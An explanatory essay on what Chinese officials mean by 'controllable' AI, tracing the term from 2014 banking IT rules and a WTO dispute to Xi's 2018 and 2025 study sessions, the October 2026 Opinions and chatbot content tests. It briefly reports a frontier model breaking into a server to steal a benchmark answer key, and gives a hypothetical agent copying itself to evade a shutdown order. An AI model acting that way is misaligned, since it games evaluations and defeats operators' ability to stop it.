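# "Controllable AI" in Chinese Policy and "Loss of Control" in Western AI Safety

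## What do the two phrases say, and why are they confused?

Chinese leaders and regulators say that artificial intelligence must be "safe, reliable and controllable" (安全、可靠、可控). Western governments and AI safety researchers warn of "loss of control", which roughly means that AI systems act outside anyone's control and people may be unable to regain it. In English, the second phrase seems to describe a failure to achieve the first, and sometimes it does. But Chinese officials used "controllable" for information technology before they used it for AI, and the word covers several quite different concerns: what a chatbot tells users about politics, whether a foreign supplier can cut off chips, and whether an engineer can stop a machine that misbehaves.

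On 9 October 2026, the Central Committee of the Chinese Communist Party and the State Council, China's cabinet, issued a set of "Opinions" on "new quality productive forces", the Party's name for growth that comes from new technology. Item ten of nineteen is almost entirely about putting AI to use in cars, phones, humanoid robots and older industries. Its last sentence instructs officials to build systems for technical monitoring, risk warning and emergency response, and to ensure that AI is "safe, reliable and controllable". The wording comes from the authorised text published by Xinhua, the state news agency, *中共中央 国务院关于发展新质生产力的意见* (2026). Item ten doesn't define "controllable" or indicate who should do the controlling.

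Western readers had at least three interpretations available before the October sentence appeared. Alex Colville, in China Media Project's *How China Sees AI Safety* (2025), found the Party's political security at the top of the safety standards that Chinese AI companies have to meet, and anyone persuaded by him will suspect that "controllable" means censored. A trade negotiator may think of market access, since "control" in Chinese policy can also mean a preference for domestic technology, as Rebecca Arcesati of the Mercator Institute for China Studies notes in DigiChina's *Forum* of July 2026. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American nonprofit that warns of catastrophe from superhuman AI, would probably recognise its own fear. Its *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026) collects Chinese statements, several of them about AI escaping human control, as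 evidence that Beijing wants to coordinate on the problem. None of the three was writing about the October sentence, so these are guesses at how each would read it. The press coverage doesn't settle the matter either, since Le Courrier du Vietnam's *IA : la Chine adopte de nouvelles orientations* (2026) described the plan as one for *garde-fous* (guardrails), which is compatible with all three interpretations.

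### The Chinese words

A reader needs seven terms to follow the Chinese texts. English translators use "control" for most of them.

| Chinese | Literal parts | Usual sense |
|---|---|---|
| 可控 (*kekong*) | can + control | controllable |
| 失控 (*shikong*) | lose + control | loss of control; also runaway, out of hand |
| 自主可控 (*zizhu kekong*) | independent + controllable | technology that a country can make, maintain and supply without depending on foreigners |
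| 管控 (*guankong*) | manage + control | what authorities do to a risk or a dangerous good |
| 监管 (*jianguan*) | supervise + manage | what regulators do to companies |
| 人类控制 (*renlei kongzhi*) | human + control | people's ability to direct, correct or stop an AI system |
| 安全 (*anquan*) | a single word | both "safety" and "security" |

可控 ("controllable") doesn't specify who does the controlling, just as "washable" doesn't specify who does the washing. When the word is applied to AI, it is also unclear what is to be controlled. The bilingual *Glossary Research on Artificial Intelligence Risks (Part II)* (2025), from CISS, a security studies centre at Tsinghua University in Beijing, applies the idea to two different things within a few lines. In one entry, the evolution of AI technology as a whole has to be "safe, reliable and controllable". In the next, "controllability" is a property of generated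 content, and engineers secure it with filters that intercept a model's inputs and outputs.

The glossary is really about 失控. Its author Li Qiang, a scholar of military law, reports that Chinese writing on AI has no established definition of the word, and defines it as a situation in which an AI system fails to run according to the goals that humans intended, or humans cannot effectively oversee it and intervene. Because either condition is enough, the definition is very broad. It would cover a badly made program that fails at its task, even if its operator could easily switch it off. Li also counts as 失控 the case of a model that helps terrorists learn to build nuclear, chemical or biological weapons. Such a model may be perfectly obedient, but the authorities have lost control of knowledge they used to guard.

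管控 and 监管 cause a different confusion, because both describe governments acting on other people. When Su Ruolin and Jia Kai discuss the 管控 of AI's international security risks, they mean something like the global regime for nuclear technology, which they think others copy too readily for AI (Su and Jia (2025), in *跨越核技术类比陷阱*, "Beyond the nuclear analogy trap"). Translations of the word can vary even within one passage. The Tsinghua glossary's entry on weapons knowledge translates 管控 first as "management" and later as "control". English-language journalism also mixes up people losing control of a technology with the state controlling companies. *Move fast, but obey the rules* (2026), in the Malaysian newspaper The Star, sets Xi Jinping's warning that AI must not "spiral out of control" beside an account of the rules that Beijing wants companies to follow.

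Chinese writers move easily between the senses because the compounds are written differently. *推动全球人工智能治理制度构建* ("Building institutions for global AI governance"; Xue, 2026), a column published six days after the Opinions, uses four of them. It opens with a foreign frontier model that broke into an open-source platform's server in July and stole the answer key to a benchmark. Xue Lan, who heads Tsinghua's institute for international AI governance, then writes that China wants AI to be "secure and controllable" (安全可控) and always under human control (人类控制), and lists loss of control (失控) next to misuse among the worries that countries share. A few lines earlier, Xue praises open-source models because they let other countries build applications on an "independent and controllable" (自主可控) basis. The danger Xue describes there is that a few countries and a few giant companies hold most of the computing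 power, data and talent, and that rich countries try to lock others into their products.

The first word in the formula, 安全, is also confusing because it covers both "safety" (preventing accidental harm) and "security" (protecting against intruders and threats to the state). One sentence in *人工智能安全治理研究报告* (2026), from CAICT, a Chinese government research institute for telecommunications, compares 人工智能安全 with 网络安全 and 数据安全, which an English translator would have to write as "AI safety", "cybersecurity" and "data security". The English version of *AI Safety Governance Framework v1.0*, a non-binding document from TC260, China's cybersecurity standards committee, switches from "security" to "safety" from one principle to the next. Colville points out that when Chinese AI companies signed a pledge on 人工智能安全 in December 2024, their English text used "AI safety and security".

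The word 安全 also covers a wide range of risks. In 2024 TC260 published a 安全 document for generative AI, which CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, translated into English. It lists more than thirty risks. Some, such as algorithmic bias and leaks of personal information, would be familiar anywhere. Others concern how a chatbot should answer questions about China's political system, and one clause calls for a check on the supply chain of the underlying hardware. A Western reader who takes the title to mean "AI safety" in the sense of the alignment literature will find very little on that subject, but the hardware clause shows that the document also covers more than censorship.

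### Why officials do not simply rephrase

The vagueness is harder to fix because officials mostly can't choose their own words. The Party uses fixed phrases called *tifa* (提法, "ways of putting it"). The study *Formulae about Culture* defines such a formula as a short, memorable phrase, taken from an authoritative text, in which nobody may change a single word. It cites Mao Zedong's 1963 remark that one correct formulation makes the whole nation flourish and one incorrect formulation brings decline. According to researchers at RAND, an American policy institute, the Party sends these phrases through its propaganda system to give the bureaucracy directions to carry out.

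The bureaucracy then repeats the phrases. Leaders use them to signal power and priorities, and subordinates use them to signal loyalty and compliance, according to China Media Project's *Small Steps for Xi Thought* (2021). That article covers the appearance of "Xi Jinping Economic Thought" in front-page headlines of the *People's Daily* on two successive days. This use of phrases as signals limits what anyone can infer from repetition. A ministry that writes "safe, reliable and controllable" may have thought hard about AI escaping human control, or it may only be showing that it has read the latest instructions.

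Changes in wording ought to be more informative, though some turn out to mean little. China Media Project's *Watchwords* (2012) makes the strong claim that the Party never uses these phrases carelessly, and observes that a phrase can be everywhere in one five-yearly Congress report and gone from the next. On that view, a swap made in May 2026 deserves attention. The business journalist Zhu Yanran reports that three government bodies, in new rules for AI agents (software that carries out tasks over many steps with little supervision), set "safe, reliable and *trustworthy*" (安全、可靠、可信) as the baseline, with no "controllable" (Zhu (2026), in *深化拓展“人工智能+”，国常会最新部署*). It seems unlikely that the regulators had stopped caring about control, especially of agents. The industry ministry helped produce those rules, and only a month earlier it and nine other departments had made "controllability and trustworthiness"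 a criterion for reviewing the ethics of AI projects (Xinhua, *China issues guideline for AI ethics governance*, 2026). By October "controllable" was back in its usual place.

Loose wording can also be useful to the people who issue it. In *Ambiguity and Clarity in China's Adaptive Policy Communication*, the political scientist Yuen Yuen Ang sorts central directives by how clear they are. "Black" directives state clearly what officials can do, "red" ones state clearly what they cannot do, and "grey" ones leave both unclear, which encourages local governments to experiment. Ang's categories apply to whole directives, but the October sentence on AI resembles a grey one because it sets a goal and lists some institutions to build without giving a threshold for judging success.

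### Who issues the texts, and whom they bind

How much a phrase matters depends on who wrote it. At the top, the Party leadership sets the line in speeches and Central Committee documents, and the State Council turns it into government policy. According to Ang, directives from these two bodies are the most important instrument of formal policy communication in China. They bind officials and affect companies indirectly. According to *中共中央、国务院印发《关于发展新质生产力的意见》* (2026), Xinhua's summary of the October Opinions, every region and department must carry them out, and officials face punishment if they rush into blind investment and cause heavy losses. The summary includes no similar threat for unsafe AI.

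How faithfully the system responds is open to dispute. The trade publication OODAloop expected state firms, investors and universities to follow the State Council's 2025 Opinions on spreading AI through the economy "in lockstep" (OODAloop's *China's State Council Issues Strategic Guidance on AI*). That expectation fits badly with Ang's picture of deliberate ambiguity, and also with the October warning, since leaders don't usually forbid blind investment unless they expect some.

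The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the internet regulator, ranks below these and has direct power over companies. Colville writes that a firm cannot legally launch a model to the public until it has filed the model with the CAC and met the CAC's standards. The CAC website also carries less binding texts, which show how wording passes down from higher bodies. For example, the October 2025 guidelines on large models in government offices begin with a statement that they implement the decisions of the Party and the State Council (CSET's *Guidelines for the Deployment and Application of Artificial Intelligence Large Models* (2026)). TC260, the standards committee, has less formal authority. Its May 2026 guideline on AI ethics is a "principle-based and reference technical document", according to the description that the World Internet Conference (2026) published, and its AI Safety Governance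 Framework is not binding. However, the CAC can require a company to meet TC260's technical standards before a launch.

These bodies don't speak for everyone in China either. Chen Yixin, the minister of state security, discusses AI risk in terms of global technological competition (China Daily's *Minister calls for AI risk control system* (2026)). The engineer Wu Hequan worries about agents (China Daily's *Humans must keep control of artificial intelligence* (2026)), and the scientist Zeng Yi worries about superintelligence (China Daily's *Superintelligence development* (2026)). "The West" is at least as mixed. It includes governments in Washington, London and Brussels, AI companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic, campaigning researchers like those at MIRI, and China specialists who disagree with one another, sometimes within the same DigiChina forum.

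### Four questions to ask of any sentence about control

Because many speakers use these phrases and their meanings vary, it helps to ask of every statement who controls, what they control, which failure they fear, and what duty follows.

Two invented sentences, "AI chips must be controllable" and "AI agents must be controllable", differ by one word. If an official writes the first with a foreign supplier in mind, it means that the Chinese state and Chinese firms must control the chip's design, manufacture and delivery. They fear that a foreign government will ban the sale, or that the supplier has hidden a back door in the hardware. They must therefore buy domestic chips and pay for factories that can make them.

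Now suppose an engineer writes the agent sentence after an agent, ordered to stop, copied itself to another server and kept working. The controller is whoever operates the agent, whatever their nationality. The thing to control is the agent's behaviour while it runs, and the fear is that nobody can halt it. The engineer must test for such behaviour before release and build a shutdown mechanism that the agent cannot reach.

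Meeting one demand does not help meet the other. Running on Chinese chips does not make an agent that resists shutdown any easier to stop, and an agent that stops when its operator asks may still run on American chips. Two people can argue for a long time about whether China takes "control" seriously if they mean different things by the word.

The October sentence is fairly good evidence on one of the four questions. It creates a duty to build monitoring, warning and emergency response, which counts against the trade reading because an emergency response team would be an odd remedy for dependence on foreign suppliers. If that dependence is addressed at all, it is in item ten, which calls for breakthroughs in core technology. It is harder to tell whether the sentence concerns censorship or runaway AI, because officials could use much the same systems to monitor for banned content or misbehaving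 agents.

Xue's column has the same list of monitoring, warning and response systems, character for character, except that it puts "laws and regulations" first and ends the sentence with AI "always under human control". Xi had joined the list to that ending in July. Hong Yanqing, a cybersecurity professor at the Beijing Institute of Technology, also ties "safe, reliable and controllable" to runaway risks that could threaten human survival, in a commentary on the second version of TC260's framework that China Daily reported. So the runaway reading has some support. But the Opinions came three months after Xi used the more explicit ending, and they instead use the one that doesn't specify who is in control.

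## What did "controllable" mean in China before it was applied to AI?

Before AI, Chinese officials wanted controllable routers, servers and office software. The usual phrase was "secure and controllable" (安全可控), which The China Project's *China and the Eight Guardian Warriors of American tech* (2017) traces to at least 2008. The industry ministry's five-year plan for 2011 to 2015 listed finance, energy and transport among the sectors that should use more "secure and controllable" products. The policy therefore predates Edward Snowden's leaks of June 2013, which made it urgent.

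Before Edward Snowden's leaks in 2013, Chinese commentators were already calling Cisco, IBM, Google, Qualcomm, Intel, Apple, Oracle and Microsoft the "eight guardian warriors" (八大金刚). These American companies' products ran much of China's internet, and the commentators compared them with the Eight-Nation Alliance, whose armies invaded Beijing in 1900. In 2012 the US House Intelligence Committee warned that China could spy through network equipment from Huawei and ZTE, so it was natural for Chinese commentators to ask whether the United States could spy through Cisco's. Snowden, a contractor for American intelligence, then revealed how widely the United States was spying, in the same week that Barack Obama planned to confront Xi Jinping about Chinese hacking of American firms. In 2016 Xi was still complaining that China was "under others' control in core technologies of key fields".

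### The two banking documents

The phrase "secure and controllable" first became a set of concrete demands in banking. On 3 September 2014 the China Banking Regulatory Commission (CBRC) and three other government bodies issued Opinion No. 39, on using "secure and controllable" technology in banks. Unusually, they defined the term. According to the Chinese edition of KPMG's *Cyber Security and the Impact on Banks in China* (2015), it meant technology that meets a bank's information security needs and whose technology, outsourcing and supply-chain risks are controllable. "Controllable" therefore describes the risks rather than the technology itself. A bank controls technology risk if it can identify, monitor and contain problems in the products it uses. Outsourcing risk is the danger of losing skills, service or data by handing work to contractors. Supply-chain risk is the danger that a broken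 supply channel or intellectual property restrictions will stop repairs and upgrades, and that the bank's systems will then go down.

This definition answers the four questions better than most later texts do. The bank controls the risks of its own equipment, and the fear is that a supplier will fail it or cut it off. The bank's duty was to buy secure and controllable technology. From 2015 each bank had to raise the share of such technology by at least 15 percentage points a year, which comes to 75% in 2019, and spend at least 5% of its annual IT budget on research into it.

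The stricter phrase "independent and controllable" (自主可控) was already in use alongside "secure and controllable" (安全可控). KPMG's Chinese edition lists the policy's aims as making information technology 安全可控 and *important* information systems 自主可控. Its English edition translates the second aim as systems that the organisation can control independently, which sounds like control by the individual bank. The Chinese phrase has a stronger national connotation because 自主 is also the first half of "indigenous innovation" (自主创新) and "indigenous intellectual property" (自主知识产权), both of which appear in the banking rules. Officials later applied the phrase to AI chips and software.

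Guideline No. 317, which the CBRC and the industry ministry issued on 26 December 2014, was detailed enough for a bank to work out whether it could buy a particular router, which No. 39 was not. The fullest account of the guideline in English is *International IT Companies Face Continuing Headwinds In China* (2015), a note from the American law firm Morrison & Foerster. The note dates the guideline to 29 December. A catalogue attached to the guideline covered about 50 sub-categories of hardware, from mainframes to printers, along with 12 of software and 6 of services. Each had its own criteria and minimum share for 2015.

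Those minimum shares ranged from 5–15% for specialised banking software, which is hard to replace, to 100% for most computer hardware and all security equipment. The 2015 quotas applied mainly to new purchases. According to Reuters' *US questions China at WTO on banking technology restrictions* (2015), they covered every new server, desktop and laptop, and half of new tablets and smartphones. The often repeated 75% was an overall goal for 2019, so a bank buying servers in 2015 faced a much stricter rule than that figure suggests.

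To count towards the quota, a product had to pass tests like these:

- Vendors had to file source code with the CBRC for every category of software, and for the software embedded in many kinds of hardware.
- A Chinese party had to own the embedded software in most network, storage and security equipment, or hold long-term rights to use it and build on it without restriction.
- Trusted computing modules, which are components that protect a computer's keys and check its integrity, needed Chinese certification. That excluded the international standard (TPM) and left the Chinese one (TCM).
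- Most vendors had to run research and service centres in China.
- For all hardware and software, "technology risk and supply chain risk" had to be controllable.

The last test is circular because it defines a controllable product as one whose risks are controllable. Some commentators took the test to mean that products must be made in China, but Morrison & Foerster thought that reading was probably too cautious.

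### What the press and law firms added

Few people outside the banks and their suppliers could check the rules, because No. 317 was still not public in March 2015, according to Regulation Tomorrow's *PRC banking regulators impose tougher IT security rules on Chinese banks* (2015). The stronger claims about the rules date from the same weeks. BCLP's *PRC Government Issues New Cybersecurity Regulations* (2015), a law firm's client bulletin, reported that foreign companies would have to build "back doors" into their products. It also attributed the rules to the Central Leading Group for Cyberspace Affairs, which Xi chaired, but they came from the CBRC and several ministries. Out-Law News (2015) relayed a Wall Street Journal report that banks would have to supply encryption keys.

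| Subject | Morrison & Foerster's account of the catalogue | What others reported |
|---|---|---|
| Source code | File it with the CBRC; details still open in February 2015 | Hand it over for most computing and networking equipment (BCLP) |
| Encryption | Use modules with Chinese certification | Supply the keys that protect data (Wall Street Journal) |
| Access for officials | No such criterion among those it lists | Build back doors, and ports for monitoring data (BCLP) |
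| Origin | Chinese ownership of, or long-term rights to, certain embedded software | Manufacture in China (unnamed commentators) |

Morrison & Foerster listed only the criteria that worried foreign vendors, but that list would surely have included a compulsory back door if there had been one. King & Wood Mallesons' more detailed *Securing China's banking IT* (2015) comes closest to mentioning one, in a line about permits for technicians "to enable monitoring by Chinese authorities". Reporters and lawyers may have mixed up two documents. A draft anti-terrorism law of November 2014, which foreign companies were protesting against at the same time, would have required telecoms and internet companies to build in a technical interface and file their encryption schemes with the authorities. Meanwhile, two Chinese certification and standards bodies were circulating a voluntary convention under which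 IT suppliers would instead leave out hidden interfaces and let users switch off remote control.

The CBRC retreated a little on 12 February 2015. It made the filing of source code negotiable, accepted proof of lawful origin in place of Chinese ownership for bundled software, and stressed that banks did not have to consider a product's nationality. However, KPMG also describes a self-assessment, which the commission had just demanded of every bank, that covered the manufacturers' countries of origin.

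### The trade dispute and the suspension

By early February the US Chamber of Commerce and 17 other business associations had written to Xi that protection against attackers depended on an open market. In March the United States took the matter to the World Trade Organization. It accepted China's right to improve cybersecurity but asked in writing, "Could China explain what 'controllable' means?" It also asked whether "indigenous" meant that Chinese nationals had written the code, that it had been written in China, or that its owner held a Chinese copyright. China replied in general terms that technological change and financial reform had created new challenges for banks, and that its measures followed international practice.

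The legal case against China was plausible but unfinished, judging by Chen Li-ling's *試析中國銀行業資訊技術規範可能引發的貿易問題* (2015), an analysis for a trade-law centre at National Chengchi University in Taiwan. The main argument rests on national treatment, the rule that a country may not treat an imported product worse than a "like" domestic one once the import has cleared customs. Chen readily established two of the three steps, that the quotas would affect sales and that they would deny imports an equal chance to compete. The third step is whether a firewall with indigenous intellectual property and one without it are "like" products, and nobody could answer that until China explained what "indigenous" meant. The missing definition also weakened the claim that the rules were a local-content requirement, which WTO investment rules forbid.

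Chen also saw a problem for the defence. National security is a legitimate objective under the WTO agreement on technical barriers to trade, but the CBRC's statutory purpose is to protect the soundness of banks and public confidence in them. No WTO panel had decided whether financial security also qualifies as a legitimate objective.

None of this reached a panel. In April the American commerce secretary, Penny Pritzker, met Premier Li Keqiang, and on 13 April the regulators sent banks a notice suspending No. 317. A protest letter from 31 trade associations, published by the American business council USCIB (2015), has the same date, so it is very unlikely to have caused the suspension. Three days later Zhao Zeliang, head of network security at the CAC, the internet regulator, explained the suspension to foreign associations. According to *CBRC "Secure & Controllable" Guidelines Officially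 Suspended*, by USITO, an American technology trade office in China, Zhao told them that parts of the guidelines did not match China's national principles and positions, but that the government would still require the CBRC to improve IT security in banks.

That was a fairly tactful way to blame a junior regulator, and it conceded nothing about the phrase "secure and controllable." The notice applied to No. 317 but not to No. 39, so the latter's definition and 75% goal remained in place. In October 2015 the insurance regulator used the phrase in its own draft rules, and the United States raised more questions at the WTO.

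### Laws, reviews and a standard

Legislators had meanwhile written the phrase into law. Article 25 of the National Security Law of July 2015 sets the goal of making core network technology, critical infrastructure, and the information systems and data of important sectors "secure and controllable". The article states aims and includes no test that a product could pass or fail.

The Cybersecurity Law, which the legislature passed on 7 November 2016, does not use the term 安全可控. Article 16 instead tells governments to promote "secure and *trustworthy*" (安全可信) network products and services. The final text does not establish whether drafters replaced "controllable" to placate foreigners or preferred "trustworthy" from the start. Article 22 still addresses two of the dangers that No. 39 had included under "controllable", by forbidding suppliers to install malicious programs or to stop security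 maintenance before the agreed period ends. Article 35 requires a national security review when operators of critical infrastructure buy products that might affect national security. An operator that uses an unreviewed product can face a fine of up to ten times its price.

The same law also requires network operators to stop the spread of banned content, such as incitement to subvert the state, but there it uses the ordinary word for "management" (管理). These documents use "controllable" for equipment and its suppliers, and other terms for the state's control of speech.

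"Controllable" returned within three months, when the CAC published draft rules for the new security reviews in February 2017 with "security and controllability" as the basic criteria. Reviewers would assess the risk that someone could illegally control, interfere with or interrupt a product, risks to personal data, and "other risks that may endanger national security and the public interest". China Daily reported that Party bodies, government departments and key industries could not use products that failed. The China Project doubted that the process would be harmless for foreign companies, and thought reviewers might decide, openly or not, that Huawei's equipment was more "controllable" than Cisco's.

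A proper technical definition came only in September 2018, when China issued GB/T 36630, a recommended national standard for rating how secure and controllable an IT product is. The standard is mainly for evaluators, though the part on general-purpose computers is also offered as a reference for suppliers and buyers. According to most Chinese commentary, *GB/T 36630.1-2018* (2018), the part on general principles, defines "secure and controllable" as a product's ability to avoid harming three rights of its user: to decide what happens to the user's data, to control the product, and to choose between products.

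If that is the wording, "controllable" means that users control their data and equipment. The risk is that a supplier will take the data, operate the equipment remotely or make the customer too dependent to leave. The duty falls mainly on the supplier, who has to show that none of this will happen, though a recommended standard can't compel anyone by itself. The definition doesn't depend on nationality, so an American company could meet it. It protects users from suppliers but not from the state. Article 28 of the Cybersecurity Law requires network operators to help the police and state security agencies with their investigations.

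### Protection or security?

Foreign companies suspected that "secure and controllable" was a euphemism for "buy Chinese", and there is good evidence for it. One stated purpose of No. 39 was to develop strategic emerging industries. King & Wood Mallesons, a firm with a large Chinese practice, found that the rules favoured domestic vendors, "though not in an express manner". Its lawyers reported that big foreign suppliers received significantly fewer orders from Chinese financial institutions in 2014, before any quota applied. The demand for research centres in China is also easier to explain as industrial policy than as a defence against spies.

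The evidence that the fear was real is at least as good. Snowden had shown that American agencies exploited American technology, and the firm's lawyers thought the leaks had at least partly triggered the rules. An inspector looking for a hidden back door would ask for source code. Banks also struggled to fix faults in mainframe software whose code they could not read, according to KPMG. The fear of being cut off looked less like a pretext after April 2018, when the American government banned American companies from selling to ZTE and brought much of ZTE's business to a halt.

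Either motive would explain the quotas, which were highest where Chinese substitutes existed and lowest where replacement was hard. A better test would have been whether regulators accepted a foreign vendor that opened its code, shared its technology and supported its products from China. Chen, Han and Zhang, three other lawyers at King & Wood Mallesons, argued that such a vendor should count as controllable and that independent control "does not mean localization". They also admitted that No. 317 had not set out criteria for independent control. The regulators suspended the guideline before it could be tested this way.

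Officials probably had both security and industrial motives. If the danger is dependence on foreign suppliers, then strengthening domestic industry is itself a security measure. An official could pursue both aims without noticing a difference, and foreign vendors would lose sales either way.

In these years, foreign readers learned to distrust the word "controllable" and check the annex. The definition in No. 39 was reasonable enough, but the trouble was in a catalogue that few outsiders had seen. Readers also learned that a rule's vocabulary could stay in use after the rule was suspended. King & Wood Mallesons had warned vendors in early 2015 that similar rules might spread beyond banking, and the insurance draft arrived eight months later. A trade lawyer who met "controllable" in a Chinese document on AI would have had good reason to search it for provisions on source code, Chinese ownership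 and purchasing quotas. The lawyer would have had much less reason to think of a machine that nobody could stop, because in all of these texts the threat to the user's control came from other people.

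## What does China require when it says AI must be "controllable"?

In July 2017 the State Council published the *New Generation Artificial Intelligence Development Plan* (新一代人工智能发展规划), which aimed to make China a world leader in AI by 2030. The plan applied to AI a word, "controllable", that had been used for routers and servers. It uses the word in at least three places, with a slightly different meaning in each. Near the start, it warns that AI could upset employment, law, privacy and relations between states, and says China must ensure AI's "safe, reliable and controllable development" (安全、可靠、可控发展). There, "controllable" describes the country's development of the technology. A later passage calls for China to lead in theory, take the high ground in technology and be "secure and controllable" in application (应用上安全可控), which concerns products in use. The third passage instructs the government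 to keep AI's development "within a secure and controllable range" (规制在安全可控范围内), and to watch its effect on jobs in the near term and on social ethics later. "Controllable" in that passage means roughly that the state can manage what AI does to society, rather than that a machine obeys its operator.

The State Council also saw AI as a means of controlling society. It expected AI to detect changes in how groups of people think and feel, and called AI's role in keeping society stable irreplaceable. For public safety, it wanted an intelligent system of "monitoring, early warning and control" (监测预警与控制体系) that would use AI to monitor people. A few pages later, it used similar language to call for a mechanism through which people would monitor the safety of AI itself.

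Xi Jinping gave the formula its current wording on 31 October 2018 at a Politburo study session, where an outside expert lectures the leadership and the general secretary then speaks. Xi asked officials to assess and prevent AI's potential risks, protect the people's interests and national security, and ensure that AI is "safe, reliable and controllable" (安全、可靠、可控). The formula no longer included the word "development", so the adjectives now described AI itself. One missing word doesn't support strong conclusions, but later documents copied this version. The *People's Daily* still quoted the passage in June 2026, in *以高水平安全护航人工智能高质量发展* ("Safeguarding high-quality AI development with high-level security"), which calls AI a key variable for national security. Xi also told the 2018 session that China must hold AI's core technologies firmly in its own hands.

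The phrase took on some engineering meaning in June 2019, when an expert committee under the science ministry included "secure and controllable" (安全可控) among its eight principles for governing AI. The committee asked for AI systems to become more transparent, explainable, reliable and controllable, until people can audit, supervise, trace and trust them. It also wanted them to keep working when someone interferes with them. Here, auditors and supervisors exercise the control, and they exercise it over a particular system rather than an industry.

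In September 2021 the same committee's ethical norms gave control to users. Under the heading "ensure controllability and trustworthiness" (确保可控可信), the norms say that people may choose whether to accept an AI service, leave an interaction with AI at any time, and halt the operation of an AI system at any time (随时中止人工智能系统的运行). The same sentence ends with the aim of keeping AI always under human control. The norms also say that suppliers should be ready to help others intervene in a system.

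This is the clearest statement in the series that someone should be able to switch an AI off, but it is also among the weakest in law, because the norms carry no penalty and set up no procedure. The right is also hard to apply beyond simple cases such as closing a chatbot window. A borrower turned down by a bank's model, for example, can hardly halt the model. The committee didn't explain who may stop a system that thousands of people share.

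### The April 2025 study session

On 25 April 2025 Xi spoke at the Politburo's first study session on AI since 2018, according to CSET's introduction to its translation of Xinhua's *At the 20th Collective Study Session of the CCP Central Committee Politburo* (2025). The readout uses 可控 twice, in two different senses. CSIS, a research institute in Washington, publishes the Chinese text alongside an English translation.

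Xi first uses the word in a paragraph about gaining an advantage. He wants China to concentrate on core technologies such as high-end chips and basic software, and to build a hardware and software foundation for AI that is "independent and controllable" and whose parts work together (自主可控、协同运行). He uses it again in a paragraph about risk, where he says China must hurry to write laws, policies, rules for applications and ethical guidelines, and to build systems for technical monitoring, risk warning and emergency response, to ensure that AI is "safe, reliable and controllable" (安全、可靠、可控).

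| | 自主可控 | 安全、可靠、可控 |
|---|---|---|
| Who controls? | China, through its firms, laboratories and government | Not stated; lawmakers and regulators do most of the work |
| What is controlled? | Chips, basic software and the systems built from them | AI |
| Which failure is feared? | Falling behind, or losing access to foreign technology | "Unprecedented" risks, with no list |
| What duty follows? | Make the core technology at home | Write rules; monitor, warn and respond |

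Some of those answers are better supported than others. Xi named the chips and the software, and admitted to "shortcomings" in core technology. The fear of losing access is an inference, though an easy one, because the United States had restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022. In the other column, only the duty is explicit in the readout. A censor, a cybersecurity engineer and a researcher worried about runaway AI could each read that paragraph as addressing the risk that concerns them.

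The two demands also call for different tools. Xi's list of supporting policies includes government procurement, taxation and intellectual property, which can help a Chinese chipmaker win customers but do nothing to make a model easier to stop. Xi's call in the readout for China to hold the initiative in AI's "development and governance" covers both demands. The leadership may well see them as parts of one project, but they are still separate tasks.

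Translation into English can add to the confusion. Xi was asking for Chinese chips, but CSIS translates the first phrase as an "autonomous, controllable, and coordinated" system. In a text on AI, "autonomous" normally describes a machine that acts without human direction, and the 2017 plan uses the same Chinese word, 自主, for unmanned systems and for drones that control themselves. An English reader could therefore think Xi wanted AI that acts alone and yet obeys, which is roughly what many alignment researchers want.

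### From "AI Plus" to October 2026

Four months later the State Council launched "AI Plus", its programme for spreading AI through the economy. The "AI Plus" Opinions list "secure and controllable" (安全可控) last among five general requirements, after forward planning, systematic layout, policies suited to each industry, and open sharing. The State Council wants new smart devices and AI agents to reach more than 70% penetration by 2027 and 90% by 2030. A later clause calls for work on opaque models, hallucination (confident false answers) and algorithmic discrimination, and repeats the demand for monitoring, warning and response, but the document sets numerical targets only for adoption.

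The 15th Five-Year Plan, which the legislature approved in March 2026, deals with these concerns in different places. According to the table of contents of the plan's outline, core technology falls in a part on scientific "self-reliance", while a part on "Digital China" covers computing power, algorithms and data in chapter 12 and a "healthy and orderly" environment for growth in chapter 14. The Party's October 2025 recommendations for the plan had asked for more "independent and controllable" (自主可控) supply chains and, separately, for better AI laws, policies, application rules and ethical guidelines, the same four items Xi had listed that April.

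That background helps explain the sentence in the October 2026 Opinions. Item ten repeats the title of the plan's chapter 12 almost word for word, then ends with the April 2025 sentence about risk, without its first half about laws. Item fifteen calls for stronger governance of AI and biotechnology, along with fewer on-site inspections and more supervision by data.

The Opinions leave out the April demand for an "independent and controllable" foundation, but the National Development and Reform Commission (NDRC), the state planning agency, repeated it on the day of publication. An NDRC official explained the prominence of AI Plus partly by saying that developing and commercializing AI is a long and complex task involving scientific breakthroughs, inputs, large-scale use and safety. Under breakthroughs, the official called for basic hardware and software that are 自主可控 ("independent and controllable"),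 and under safety, for AI that is 安全、可靠、可控 ("safe, reliable and controllable"). The wording matches the readout from eighteen months before. An agency responsible for industrial planning uses the two phrases for different requirements, which is good evidence that the safety formula doesn't simply mean "buy Chinese".

The same official said that China can't get core technology by asking, buying or begging for it, but also that it must pursue self-reliance under more open conditions. The official told planners to look ahead for hidden dangers in "technology ethics, data security and industrial risk". That list supports a broad reading of the October sentence, in which a machine escaping control is at most one of many dangers.

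Zhang Hongshi, who heads the Guangxi Academy of Social Sciences, tried to define "secure and controllable" in the *People's Daily* on 1 December 2026, in *加快构建安全可控的人工智能发展体系* ("Speeding up a secure and controllable system for AI development"). He wrote that such a system has preventable risks, controllable technology, traceable responsibility and effective supervision. The second criterion is circular, like the definition in the 2014 banking catalogue. The other three reflect an administrator's idea of control, in which a system is controllable if an inspector can find out what happened, who is responsible and what to do next, regardless of what happens inside the model.

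### What a chatbot developer has to do

For a company that wants to offer a chatbot to the Chinese public, control has a much more exact meaning. The developer controls the text its model generates, and control fails when the model gives a forbidden or harmful answer. The clause on guardrails in version 2.0 of TC260's AI Safety Governance Framework links the slogan to the tests because it refers to the controllability of *generated content*. A guardrail is a filter around a model that checks what users type and what the model answers.

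The Framework is advice, but the Interim Measures for generative AI services, which the CAC and six other government bodies issued in 2023, are law. Article 4 requires providers to uphold "socialist core values" and forbids content that incites people to subvert the state, damages the national image or undermines social stability, along with terrorism, ethnic hatred, pornography and harmful falsehoods. The Measures apply to services for the public in China, so they do not cover a laboratory that builds a powerful model and uses it only in-house.

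The detailed tests come from a 2024 TC260 document, which CSET translated. A recommended national standard, GB/T 45654, followed in November 2025, but the figures below come from the 2024 document.

Before collecting training data from a source, the developer samples the source and rejects it if more than 5% of the sample is illegal or harmful. After collection, the developer checks the data again, then filters all of it with keywords, automatic classifiers and human inspection. To confirm that the filtering worked, reviewers read at least 4,000 random items, of which at least 98% must be acceptable. A developer that uses foreign material has to combine it with Chinese material.

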